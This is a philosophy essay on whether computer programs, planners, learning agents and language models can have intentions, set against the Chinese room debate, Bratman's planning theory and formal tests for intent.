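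The planner looks more promising. It stores B1, C1, D1 before the robot moves, then issues each move from that list. But if somebody picks up the robot and puts it on D1, the loop ends as it would after a successful trip, because the program checks only whether the position matches the goal. Its goal entry is here more like Ava's desire to be on D1 than her intention to walk there. A programmer could fix this with a few lines that record how the robot arrived. Searle would still object that the entries have conditions of satisfaction only because we read them as names of cells.

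### Does the whole room understand?

The most common reply to the Chinese room, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a larger system. He does the work of a computer's processor, and nobody claims that the processor understands. According to this reply, the whole system understands, including the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stacks of symbols. Similarly, no single line of the planner's code looks for a way to D1, so if anything there intends to reach D1, it must be the running program as a whole.

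Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. If critics say that a subsystem in him does, Searle replies that it "knows" only which squiggle follows which. He also asks what reason there is to believe that any such subsystem understands Chinese. If input, output and a program in between were enough for understanding, the stomach would understand things too, since we can describe digestion as information processing.

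As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Jack Copeland objects to the inference that if a man can't do something, no part of him can. Part of a cricketer's brain may solve tensor equations so that he can catch a ball, although he can't solve them himself. David Cole and Ned Block think that memorising the rules would produce something like two persons in one head. Cole points out that if Searle's critics ask the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast, the answers won't describe Searle or draw on his memories or opinions. Cole concludes that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to somebody other than Searle, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that there is no understanding.

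These objections do seem to show that the argument isn't a proof, because "I don't understand" does not entail "nothing here understands". But they give little reason to think that anything there does understand. Cole's conclusion is only conditional, and the main reason for concluding that something does understand is the quality of the conversation. Dennett would accept that reason, but Searle designed the room to show that it isn't good enough.

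### Would a body help?

According to the robot reply, the man in the room doesn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means because he has never connected it with a hamburger. Proponents of the reply would put the computer in a robot with cameras and arms to connect its symbols with the things they stand for.

Searle thinks the planner would have no intentions even if it controlled a robot. Suppose he runs the planner by hand. The robot's sensors supply slips of paper with unfamiliar shapes on them, which report the robot's position and whether the next cell is free. He looks up the rules and hands out another shape, which sends the robot north. He sees only shapes, doesn't know there is a robot, and doesn't intend to move it round a box. Since he is doing everything the program does, Searle concludes that nothing in the robot intends this either.

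That conclusion has the same gap as Searle's answer to the systems reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary giant robot that smashes up much of Tokyo while Searle, inside it, follows his rulebook. Searle wouldn't be guilty of the killings, because he isn't the one doing them, but that leaves open whether somebody else is. Jerry Fodor agreed that a program alone can't give symbols content, but thought that the right causal links to the world could do so for a robot's symbols. He thought Searle's case showed only that a link through a little man with a rulebook isn't the right one. He admitted that nobody knew what the right links were.

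Searle points out that the robot reply concedes that thinking is more than manipulating symbols. Anyone who accepts the reply has to say that the planner's code is about nothing while it sits in a file, but might be about a box once it steers a robot. The remaining dispute is whether the robot's connections to the world can give the code meaning if nothing inside the robot knows about them. Searle assumes they can't, while philosophers such as Dretske and Millikan, who trace meaning to learning or selection, think no such knowledge is needed.

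In a third reply, the program copies every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responds by imagining the man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes laid out like those neurons, and finds no understanding there either. He first appealed to what he himself would understand, but now he relies on our reluctance to believe that plumbing could understand anything. Zenon Pylyshyn challenges Searle by imagining a speaker's neurons replaced one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. The speaker would presumably keep talking as before, but on Searle's view might at some point stop meaning anything by the words.

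Searle also says that simulated understanding shouldn't count as understanding, just as a simulated fire burns nothing down and a simulated rainstorm gets nobody wet. But when the planner simulates a person looking for a route, it finds a route the robot can follow. Chalmers suggests that a simulation of something is the real thing when being that thing depends only on how the parts are organised. He and Searle disagree about whether intending is like fire or like finding a route, and the comparison doesn't settle who is right.

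### The wall that runs a word processor

In 1980 Searle assumed that a computer at least manipulates symbols, but ten years later, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he withdrew even that. He says there that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in its molecules' movements matches the program's structure. He adds that a big enough wall is running every program, including any that the brain runs.

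The trick is easy to do with the thermostat program. When its readings were 20, 18, 20, 22 and 20 degrees, its heater was off, on, on, off and off. We can take five successive states of a patch of wall and call the second and third "heater on" and the others "heater off". We can then label five states of another patch as the readings. Under these labels, the wall has gone through the same sequence as the program.

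But the program also fixes what would have happened with other readings. If the second reading had been 22, the heater would have stayed off. The labels on the wall cover only what did happen, so nothing guarantees that a change in the "readings" patch would have changed the other patch to match. This is the core of Chalmers's 1996 reply, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports similar replies from Block and Haugeland. To run a program, a thing must have parts whose states correspond to the program's states, and those parts must cause one another to change as the program describes for every possible input, including inputs that never come. Chalmers also requires separate parts of the program's state to correspond to separate parts of the machine. Otherwise a single dial with a long list of labels could simulate all the complexity. A machine has to meet few such conditions to run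 the greeting program, which takes no input and has almost no internal states, but billions to run the planner.

Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation could probably deal with the wall. Preston separates that argument from Searle's deeper one, which is that syntax is relative to an observer. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle compares having a certain mass with being a bathtub. An object would keep its mass if we all died, but it is a bathtub only for people who use it as one. Nothing in physics makes a voltage a 1, so in his view being a computer is like being a bathtub. Computation then can't explain the mind, because it can't exist without minds.

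Chalmers's conditions weaken this argument considerably. The robot would have gone straight on if C1 had been free, and this is true even if "1" is only our name for a voltage. Someone who thinks that organisation can give a machine intentions can appeal to facts of this kind without using the word "syntax". That leaves Searle with his original claim that such organisation is not enough for content.

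### Dennett's vending machine

Dennett rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality. In his 1987 essay *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*, he describes the "two-bitser", a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. When a quarter goes in, the machine enters a state we can call Q and releases a drink. A metal slug of the right size and weight also puts it into Q, and then we say that the machine has made a mistake.

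Now somebody ships the machine to Panama, where quarter-balboa coins also put it into Q. If the new owners chose it because it accepts these coins, Q now means "quarter-balboa here", and entering Q for an American quarter would be a mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed. What Q means and whether the machine has made an error depend on its job in its surroundings.

Searle can accept all of this, since it is what he means by derived intentionality. Dennett then claims, more controversially, that people are in the same position, except that natural selection gave their inner states their functions. He imagines a man who wants to survive into the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to carry his frozen body there. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots, and over the centuries it may form projects that its builder never thought of. On Searle's view these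 projects are not the robot's own, because they all derive from the builder's purpose. But biologists describe human bodies as survival machines for genes. Dennett concludes that if the robot's aims are borrowed because of where they came from, ours are too.

Searle's side has a good answer to part of this. Natural selection has no purposes and is a designer only in an as-if sense, so human intentionality can't derive from it in the way that the meaning of a French word derives from French speakers. Dennett accepts that selection doesn't represent anything, and takes this to show that meaning can arise without coming from something that already has it. If so, a robot's states may not need to get their meaning from its builder either. Searle still needs a reason to think that people's mental states have definite contents of their own, apart from their origins and surroundings, and he finds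 it in consciousness.

### Baker's argument from the first person

Lynne Rudder Baker linked intention to the first person in *Why Computers Can't Act* (1981). Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, takes her argument apart and strengthens it where she had left it loose:

1. An agent in its own right must be able to form intentions.
2. To form intentions, it must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
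3. Machines necessarily lack one.
4. So machines can't be agents in their own right.

The second step comes from Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend something is to be disposed to think, with endorsement, "I shall do A". No description of a person can replace that "I". Oedipus, for example, can sensibly demand that the killer of Laius be found, because he doesn't realise that he is the killer. Baker adds that anyone who thinks "I shall do A" must be able to recognise thoughts as her own, and is therefore self-conscious.

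Baker's third step is that a computer only transforms separate pieces of input by rules. All of this input is third-person information, and no amount of it guarantees first-person knowledge. The planner could store every fact about the robot in this room without ever thinking that it is that robot. The greeting program prints the word "I", but for Baker this isn't first-person reference. She also thinks computers can't make assertions, since asserting is intentional, so the greeting program isn't lying when it prints its sentence.

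Berkich attacks the second step first. Donald Davidson's account of intention does not mention "I". On that account, Ava presses a switch with the intention of lighting the room if she favours lighting the room, believes that pressing the switch will do it, and these two states cause her in the right way to press it. Baker could answer that Ava must believe that she herself will light the room. Berkich replies that the belief only has to be about Ava, and she need not think of herself as "I". The planner has something like such a belief. Its position entry contains no name, but it is about this robot because the readings come from this robot. If two robots run the same code, each has an entry for its own position.

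Berkich also objects that Baker's condition would be too slow for people. A caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before fleeing from a sabre-toothed tiger would lose time. This objection is weaker, because Castañeda requires only a disposition to have the thought, and the caveman could have that disposition while he climbs.

Baker later relaxed the requirement, allowing that infants and animals have a rudimentary first-person perspective, which needs no concept of oneself. A dog that digs where it buried a bone reasons from its own point of view without thinking about itself. Berkich suggests extending this to machines such as the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which received their destinations from mission control but built maps and assessed routes on the spot. The planner does the same in 25 cells. Berkich calls what the rovers do the crudest sort of intention-formation,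 and admits that someone would still have to show that computation can produce beliefs and desires, which Searle denies.

Berkich responds to the third step by arguing that Baker's idea of programming is too narrow. She treats every program like the notched plastic disc in a wind-up toy car, which fixes the route in advance, but sensors can give a machine information that no programmer supplied. Berkich is right about sensors, but Baker can reply that they only deliver more third-person information. A better objection is that people don't acquire their first-person perspective by inference either. Oedipus has one before he knows anything about the killer of Laius. So although nobody could derive such a perspective from information, it may still be possible to build a machine that has one from the start. Baker would need to explain why it isn't, and the likeliest explanation is that self-consciousness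 requires consciousness and machines have none. Berkich doesn't take up that question, and thinks no roboticist could sensibly claim at present that her robot has experiences.

### Must an intention be one that could become conscious?

A woman who is asleep can still intend to catch the 8:15 train. So if intentions require consciousness, they can't require it at every moment. Searle says that we understand an unconscious intentional state only in terms of its accessibility to consciousness, which he calls the connection principle. On this view, the sleeper has an intention because her brain is in a state that could produce the conscious thought of catching the train.

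Searle argues for the principle from the fact that people always think of a thing in some particular way. A man can want water without wanting H2O, although they are the same stuff. Searle thinks facts about neurons and behaviour can never fully settle which of these the man wants, and that only the conscious desire settles it. He concludes that a state that could never become conscious would have no definite content.

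The planner shows that behaviour settles more than this suggests. When the cat was asleep on D1, one could ask whether the program was looking for D1 or for the cat's cell. If the cat is on A5 instead, the robot still goes to D1, so the program wasn't looking for the cat's cell. This sort of test can't separate descriptions that always pick out the same thing, but it can rule out others. The connection principle also has a serious drawback, which is that it conflicts with how psychologists explain vision and grammar. They appeal to unconscious rules that nobody can bring to mind, and Searle has to say that no such rules are there, only neurons that work as if they were following them.

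Some philosophers go further and hold that original intentionality comes from what experience is like, a view called phenomenal intentionality. Terry Horgan thinks this is the real lesson of the Chinese room. One argument for the view is that when two people listen to the news in French and only one knows the language, they hear the same sounds but have different experiences. On this view, asking whether the planner intends to reach D1 means asking whether it is conscious, or at least whether it could be.

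The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an awkward case for this view. Suppose someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7 and you answer "12", but you experienced hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. Everything else in you worked as it should for the question that was asked. Arguably you understood that question, in which case your experience did not determine what you understood. Evolution poses a further puzzle. Selection acts on what creatures do, so if a creature without real understanding could behave exactly like one with it, selection could not have favoured real understanding. Searle's defenders can answer that brains may have had no other way of producing the behaviour, but this would make understanding a fact about how evolution happened to solve a problem.

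### Language models

Schank's hand-built programs could answer a few questions about restaurants. By 2015 Schank himself was saying that no computer can understand what you tell it. Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive, have since made fluent conversation like the room's ordinary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ChatGPT readily explains the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger". In 2024 it answered yes when asked whether it understood English words, but when the questioner brought up Searle's argument, it answered that it didn't truly understand meaning in the human sense. The encyclopedia treats the contradiction as a sign that such systems would still fail Turing's test. The contradiction is poor evidence for or against understanding, since a developer could train a model to give one answer consistently.

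Research on what happens inside the models is more useful here. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity corresponding to Texas before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced that activity with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model had not simply stored the sentence with its ending, as the route table stores its moves. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz argue that findings like this make it hard to maintain that the models merely imitate patterns of language. They distinguish three levels of understanding: having a concept, keeping track of facts, and grasping a principle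 that connects those facts. They think that models show signs of each.

These findings don't contradict Searle's premises, since he never claimed that the rulebook had to be a simple list. He could say that the researchers have found another symbol between "Dallas" and "Austin", and that it stands for Texas only because they know what to compare it with. The experiment casts doubt on the second claim, because the pattern has a steady effect on the model's answers whether or not anyone has labelled it. But a model trained only on text is connected to Dallas through what people have written about the city, so its words arguably still borrow their meaning from those writers. Giving the model a camera and a body would weaken that argument, though Searle would answer as he answered the robot reply.

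## The view that an intention is a working part of a planning system

Many philosophers think of an intention as a state that does a certain job in an agent, just as a carburettor is whatever mixes air and fuel in an engine, regardless of what it is made of. If they are right, we can look for an intention in a program before settling the dispute between Searle and his critics. We first work out what the job is, then check whether any part of the code does it.

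### Reasons as causes

Anscombe's question "Why?", which asks for the agent's reason, applies to an action only under some description of it. Suppose the pump in her example squeaks. The man can tell us why he is working the pump, but if we ask why he is making that noise, he may say he hadn't noticed it. He does both with one arm movement, but only working the pump is intentional. The robot's move north from B1 also has several descriptions. It is a move to B2 and perhaps also a move towards the window, but the program stores nothing about windows. If the planner has a reason for the move, it is a reason for moving to B2.

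On Davidson's account, Ava's attitude and belief about the light had to cause her to press the switch. To see why he required a cause, suppose she wants both milk and exercise, and believes that walking to the shop will get her both. If she goes only for the milk, she has two reasons for walking but acts on one, and for Davidson the difference is that only her wish for milk made her go. On this theory, to say that she walked with the intention of getting milk is to describe the walk in terms of her reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the theory doesn't treat her intention as a further state alongside the wish and the belief.

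But a reason can cause the right action in the wrong way. Davidson describes a climber roped to a companion who has lost his footing. The climber wants to save himself and knows that he could do so by letting go of the rope, and the thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. His wish and his belief caused him to let go, but he didn't do it intentionally. The nephew in Searle's example who ran over his uncle is a similar case. Philosophers call these deviant causal chains, and Davidson despaired of saying in general what makes a chain the right one.

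Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, say that an action is intended only if the agent had an alternative, and that the climber had none when he let go. That seems true but doesn't explain much. We say he had no alternative because his hand was out of his control, and a theory of intentional action should explain what that control is. Their answer works better for the nephew, who thought it very unlikely that the pedestrian was his uncle and so would have preferred to miss him.

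The problem is easier for programs than for the climber, because the code shows how a move is supposed to come about, and nobody has a listing like this for the climber. Suppose the planner's search overheats the processor, a motor short-circuits, and the robot rolls east to B1, where the plan would have sent it. Planning caused the move, but not through the line that takes the first cell of the plan and moves the robot there. The program also hasn't deleted B1 from the plan, so the step is still in memory as one to be carried out.

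### Bratman on plans

Michael Bratman thinks that desires and beliefs can't do everything intentions do. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) points out that people settle on plans in advance, sometimes choosing between options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive. Suppose Ava can get to a wedding on Saturday by train or by bus, and likes both equally. On Monday she decides on the 8:15 train. She still finds both journeys equally attractive, but she is now committed to the train. Bratman (1987) develops this into a theory in which intentions are parts of larger, partly filled-in plans.

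Ava's commitment affects what she does. She will go to the station on Saturday unless something changes, whereas a mere desire to take the train would be only one consideration among others. The commitment also affects her thinking before then by giving her a series of problems to solve. Her plan can leave the details open on Monday, but she has to work out how to get to the station before it is too late. Bratman calls this demand means-end coherence.

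The plan also rules things out, so Ava can't sensibly arrange to have breakfast across town at 8:30. Desires aren't restricted in this way. Bratman can want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today while knowing that he can't do both, but he would be irrational to intend both. He requires that it be possible to carry out all of a person's intentions together in a world where her beliefs are true. This requirement is practical, because plans that clash with one another or with the facts are no use for coordinating what she does over time and with other people.

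Finally, an agent doesn't readily reconsider an intention. Ava won't compare the bus and the train again every evening, because that would waste her time, and friends who expect to meet her train couldn't rely on her. But she would reconsider if the railway announced a strike.

A person can intend to do something without being sure that she will succeed. Bratman can intend to stop at a bookshop on his way home even though he knows that he often forgets such things once he is on his bicycle. He would be open to criticism only if he intended to stop there while believing that he wouldn't.

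These demands apply to intending but not to aiming. Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and steering a missile towards a target in each. He knows the machines are linked so that he can't hit both targets, but each game is difficult, so playing both improves his chances of hitting one. He intentionally hits target 1. But if he had intended to hit it, he would also have intended to hit target 2, since he was trying equally hard for both. He would then have had two intentions that he knew he couldn't carry out together, which would have been irrational. Playing both games was reasonable, so Bratman concludes that he intended to hit neither target, though he must have intended something, such as to try for each. Steering towards a target therefore doesn't amount to intending to hit it, so the target-seeking torpedo's steering doesn't settle whether it intends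 to hit its target.

### The two bombers

Bratman uses his account to separate what people intend from what they merely expect. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* describes his example of two bombers who both want to weaken an enemy country. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school to kill the children and terrify the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that the explosion will also kill the children in a school next door.

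Both men expect the children to die, but only Terror Bomber's plan depends on their deaths. He has to find out when the children will be at school. If he is considering a troop movement that would cause the town to be evacuated, he has a reason to reject it. If his first bomb misses, he will try again. Strategic Bomber does none of this for the sake of the deaths, and he would still bomb the plant if the town evacuated the school.

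Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, objects that the example leaves too much open, including the two men's psychology, to explain why terror bombing is morally worse. Bratman's distinction can withstand this objection because it concerns what the bombers intend, not how wrong their actions are. But it does depend on their psychology, since we need to know what each man would do if the deaths and the military gain did not occur together.

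Courts do not always excuse people for results they foresaw but did not aim at. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) discusses a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He doesn't aim at the passengers' deaths, but he knows that they are virtually certain if the bomb explodes. Lawyers call this oblique intent, and in English law it can be enough for murder. Bratman's account fits what lawyers call direct intent, which covers a person's aims and the means to them.

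### Commitment in logic and code

In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque turned Bratman's ideas into a formal logic. They say an agent has a persistent goal if it wants something to become true, believes that it isn't true yet, and won't give up the goal until it believes that it has succeeded or never will. An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of first believing that it is about to do the action and then doing it. The belief condition excludes the nephew, who didn't believe that he was about to run over his uncle.

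This definition of intention also excludes side effects. If Strategic Bomber learns that the school is empty, he stops expecting any deaths and does nothing to bring them about, so they were never a persistent goal of his. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, as in the bomber example, an intention leads the agent to work out how to achieve it, rule out conflicting options, and keep track of success and try again after failure.

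The route planner contains something close to a persistent goal in one line of code, `while position is not goal and plan is not empty`. The program keeps going until the robot reaches the goal or the map shows no route to it. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call this kind of commitment fanatical. A less fanatical agent could also give up a goal when the reason for it lapsed. If somebody wants the robot to go to D1 to fetch a parcel that someone else has already taken, the planner will still send the robot there, because it stores no reason for going.

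BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. A typical BDI program keeps a separate store for each. It repeatedly updates its beliefs from its inputs, chooses which goals to pursue, adds plans for them to its intentions, and carries out the next step of a plan. But *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) points out that BDI frameworks usually take intention as a basic notion. Such frameworks specify how a program should manage its intentions once it has some, and the programmer decides which store to label "intentions".

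### One run of the planner

Suppose again that the robot is on A1 and the goal is D1, but this time there are boxes on both C1 and C2, and the map shows neither.

| Robot on | Stored plan | Next cell | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | B1, C1, D1 | B1, free | moves the robot, deletes B1 from the plan |
| B1 | C1, D1 | C1, box | marks C1 on the map, searches again |
| B1 | B2, C2, D2, D1 | B2, free | moves the robot, deletes B2 from the plan |
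| B2 | C2, D2, D1 | C2, box | marks C2 on the map, searches again |
| B2 | B3, C3, D3, D2, D1 | B3, free | moves the robot, then does the same for the other four cells |
| D1 | empty | none | stops |

The stored route meets several of Bratman's conditions. It controls where the robot goes and settles choices that would otherwise stay open, such as the choice between the tied routes to C3. It is consistent with the map, because the search never picks a route through a marked cell and the program replaces the old route as soon as the robot finds a box on it. The planner also shows means-end coherence, since the goal sets a problem and the route solves it. However, the search fills in every step at once, while Ava can leave the details of her trip until later in the week.

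The planner doesn't really resist reconsideration. Suppose somebody takes the box off C2 just after the program has planned its third route. The robot could now reach D1 from B2 in three moves, but it follows the stored five-move route because the program has no instruction for removing a mark from the map, so it can't detect that the shorter route is open. Ava, by contrast, sticks to the train because it isn't worth deciding again, and she can tell when it becomes worth it.

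The planner also meets the condition of consistency among intentions in name only. It can hold only one goal at a time, so typing in A5 erases D1 and the two never conflict. It therefore never has to reject an option because of something it already plans to do. Bratman's main argument for the condition was that people have many plans to fit together, whereas the planner has only the steps of one route.

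The stored route is a better candidate for an intention than the stored goal, because the program selected the route, while the goal came from outside, like an order. But the route is only a way of getting to D1, and it would be odd if the planner intended to go through B3 in order to reach D1 without intending to reach D1. So if we deny that the goal is an intention, we should probably deny that the route is one too.

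### Testing for intention by guaranteeing the result

The bomber cases suggest a test for intention that doesn't require us to find a plan inside the agent. We imagine that a result is guaranteed whatever the agent does, and ask whether the agent still has reason to choose the same act. In McCarthy's test for deliberate action, we instead change the intention and see what happens to the output.

Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance. The burning garage brings him the payment and, as a side effect, destroys Alice's car. If the payment is worth 10 units to Bob, the loss of the garage −4, and the loss of Alice's car −1 because he likes her, then he gets 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 units by lighting the fire and 0 by not lighting it. The next step is to work out what he would get without lighting a fire if each result were guaranteed in turn.

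| Guaranteed result | Bob's utility if he lights no fire | As good as 5? | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer pays | 10 | yes | yes |
| The garage burns | 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 | yes | yes |
| The car is destroyed | −1 | no | no |

If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would rather keep his garage. If the garage were going to burn anyway, he would not need to light the fire, so he intends the garage to burn even though he would prefer not to lose it. If the car were going to be lost anyway, he would still have the same reason to light the fire, so losing the car is a side effect.

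Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner state the test for an agent that assigns probabilities to the ways its acts might turn out and chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Let *a* be the act it chooses, *b* an alternative, and *Y* a set of results. The agent intends to affect everything in *Y* if, for some alternative *b*,

```
EU(a) <= EU(b, with Y fixed as a would have left it)
```

and no smaller set would do. EU stands for expected utility. The definition uses sets because people sometimes act for several reasons that are too weak on their own. Ward and colleagues imagine that Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and that no one of these benefits would be enough. Guaranteeing all three removes her reason to give, so she intends all three. She will also receive the charity's newsletter, but she doesn't intend to, because adding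 it to the set makes no difference.

The answer can depend on how somebody sets up the model. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model treats the collision and the man's death as separate results, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find that the bystander intends to hit him but not to kill him. If the model treats them as a single result, she intends his death. They think the single result is appropriate when she can't imagine hitting him without killing him. Her intention then depends on how she sees the situation, which is reasonable for a person, but anyone applying this approach to a program has to show that the program sees the situation at all.

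What someone intends also depends on which alternative their choice is compared with. In their example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Another job would pay the same and please his parents. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is the other job, he intends only to impress her, since he would have had the money anyway.

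Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner next say that the particular outcome an agent intends is the best one it considers possible. Ward and colleagues find a fault in this definition. Suppose an app recommends videos and benefits when people keep watching. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the app, but the app can't make anybody fall asleep. The definition still implies that the app intends this outcome. Ward and colleagues instead apply the test to each particular situation, and prove that on their definition an agent never intends an outcome that would have been the same whatever it did.

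### Applying the test to programs

The greeting program lacks what these definitions require. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require at least two possible actions, and the program can only print its sentence. Their example is somebody with epilepsy, who can't have intended a seizure because nothing else was possible. We could add "print nothing" to the list of actions, but the program has no part that chooses between the two. It also has no utilities to compare and no information about what printing leads to. The programmer had all of these, so she may have intended to greet someone.

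Ward and colleagues also offer a version of the test that uses only behaviour. If a system changes its policy once a result is guaranteed, it intended that result. They try this on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. When a user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, its output advised him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, the output advised him to chew the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him medical help.

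The same method gave a stranger result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive. The model translated them, but it refused when the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive. Taken literally, this result means that GPT-4 had intended him to learn how. Ward and colleagues suggest that mentioning the explosive may have made the model recognise what the text was about, or give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome, which is a general difficulty with testing a system by telling it things.

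The test is also hard to apply to fixed code, because a policy is the complete rule for what a system does after each possible history of inputs, and a fixed program never changes that rule. Ward and colleagues avoid this problem for GPT-4 by counting a reply with a different meaning as a change of policy. For the planner, we can treat each stored route as a policy and the search as what selects it. If the robot is already on D1, the search returns an empty route, so by this test the planner intends to get the robot there. The greeting program fails the test because it prints the same thing whatever outcome we guarantee.

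The thermostat program can also pass Ward and colleagues' behavioural test if we count a change in its output as a change of policy, because the heater stays off when sunshine keeps the room above 21 degrees. Ward and colleagues accept that the test may cover a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate the better a system fits the model of a rational agent. This view is close to Dennett's. The version with probabilities and utilities is stricter, but to apply it to a program we first have to know what the program believes and wants.

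### A goal entry that is about nothing

A defender of Searle will say that all of this assumes what it needs to prove. If a programmer renames the variable `goal` to `x7` and replaces the letters "D1" with others, consistently throughout the program, the robot moves exactly as before, so neither name contributes anything.

Defenders of the planning view can agree about the names, because their case rests on what the entry does. Whatever it is called, the entry starts the search, determines which way the robot turns, and stops the run when the position matches it. But these facts concern only how the entry works with the rest of the program, and the same program would work equally well for the 25-position puzzle. This role explains why the entry is more like an intention than a belief, but not why it is about a corner of this room.

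Bratman's theory was not meant to explain how mental states come to be about things. He starts with people whose beliefs and desires are already about trains and bookshops, and asks what makes an intention different. The formal definitions likewise start with an agent that already has beliefs and utilities. The objection therefore shows that the planning view is incomplete. Defenders could complete it by adding an account of content, perhaps based on the robot's connections to the room or the history of its states, but building a planner and labeling its parts does not provide that account.

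### Intending without planning

Other critics think the planning view is too strict. People change gear and lock their front doors intentionally without working out a plan. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin 2022, released in 2025) makes this argument for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and receives numerical rewards. A model-free learner tends to repeat whatever brought rewards in similar situations, without predicting what its actions will lead to. Once training ends, it just looks up what to do. In the 25-cell room, it could end up with a list of moves much like the route table.

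Ashton and Franklin use a definition by the legal philosopher R. A. Duff. A person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants it, believes that her act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The definition does not refer to a plan. They suggest that a learner wants the results it is rewarded for. Training makes the learner more likely to choose actions that led to those results, and they argue that this can stand in for believing that an action works and acting on that belief.

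They admit that this may be stretching belief too far, and it probably is. Duff's definition concerns what the agent believes when it acts. A trained learner tends to take an action because that action worked in the past, but it may contain nothing that represents the action as working now. Ashton had already noted in 2021 that a model-free learner might not predict the result of any of its actions, although direct intent in law requires the person to foresee the result as at least possible.

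Duff also offers a test of failure, under which people intend those effects whose absence would, in their own eyes, make the action a failure. Ashton and Franklin think this might suit learners that store, for each situation, the total reward they expect from there on. Such a program could register something like disappointment when it gets less than it expected. This suggestion is more promising because the expected reward is already stored when the program acts. But a single number for expected reward doesn't show which result the learner was after. If it expects 10 and gets 2, the shortfall is the same whether it failed to reach D1 or reached it late.

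Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only some of what people call intention. A model-free learner might steer a robot to D1 with the intention of getting it there, much as a driver changes gear intentionally. But it has nothing like Ava's decision on Monday to take Saturday's train, because it doesn't decide what to do ahead of time.

Ashton and Franklin conclude that a model-free learner may count as having intentions only when we consider it together with its training environment. If aiming to reach D1 and aiming to avoid A5 would have produced the same moves, the list of moves doesn't show which the robot was supposed to do, but the record of which results earned rewards could.

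## The view that goals must be acquired through learning or selection

Suppose one program has learned a list of moves that takes the robot to D1, and a programmer has typed the same list by hand. Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan think that a state's history helps determine what it is about and what it is for. On their view, the two lists may differ in these respects even though they do the same thing.

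### Indicating something, and having the job of indicating it

Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) starts from natural signs. A wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew fast in its fifth year, whether or not anybody reads it. One sign can indicate many things. Lockery and Stich's *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (1989) explains that the same ring may also indicate a rainy year if the tree grew in a dry place.

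Signs of this kind can't be wrong. According to *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig 1993), a state indicates something, in Dretske's strict sense, only if the probability of that thing given the state is one. If the ring could have been wide for some other reason, it didn't indicate fast growth. To allow for false beliefs, Dretske says that a state represents something when it has the function of indicating it. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" no longer indicates how much petrol there is, but it still has that function, so it misrepresents an empty tank. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* calls this the most popular way of explaining error, as a state's failure to perform its function of carrying information.

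Engineers gave the gauge and the metal strip in an old thermostat their functions. They connected the strip to the furnace because they knew it bends as the room warms. Dretske is looking for a state that acquires its function without help from anyone who knows what it indicates.

### What set the mechanism up

Lockery and Stich imagine visiting a friend as the day gets warmer. His garage door opens because the heat has bent a strip in a thermostat and closed a circuit. Dretske calls the heat the triggering cause. A separate question is why the thermostat controls the garage door and not the furnace. The friend may have wanted to cool the house, let the dog out, or play a joke. Whatever led him to connect the thermostat to the door is the structuring cause. In a later paper, *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), Dretske applies the distinction to computers. Moving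 the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

In the thermostat program, a reading of 18 turns on the heater because of the line `if t < 19: heater = on`. The programmer wrote that line because she knew that low readings indicate cold rooms. The connection between low readings and cold rooms affected the program only through her knowledge of it.

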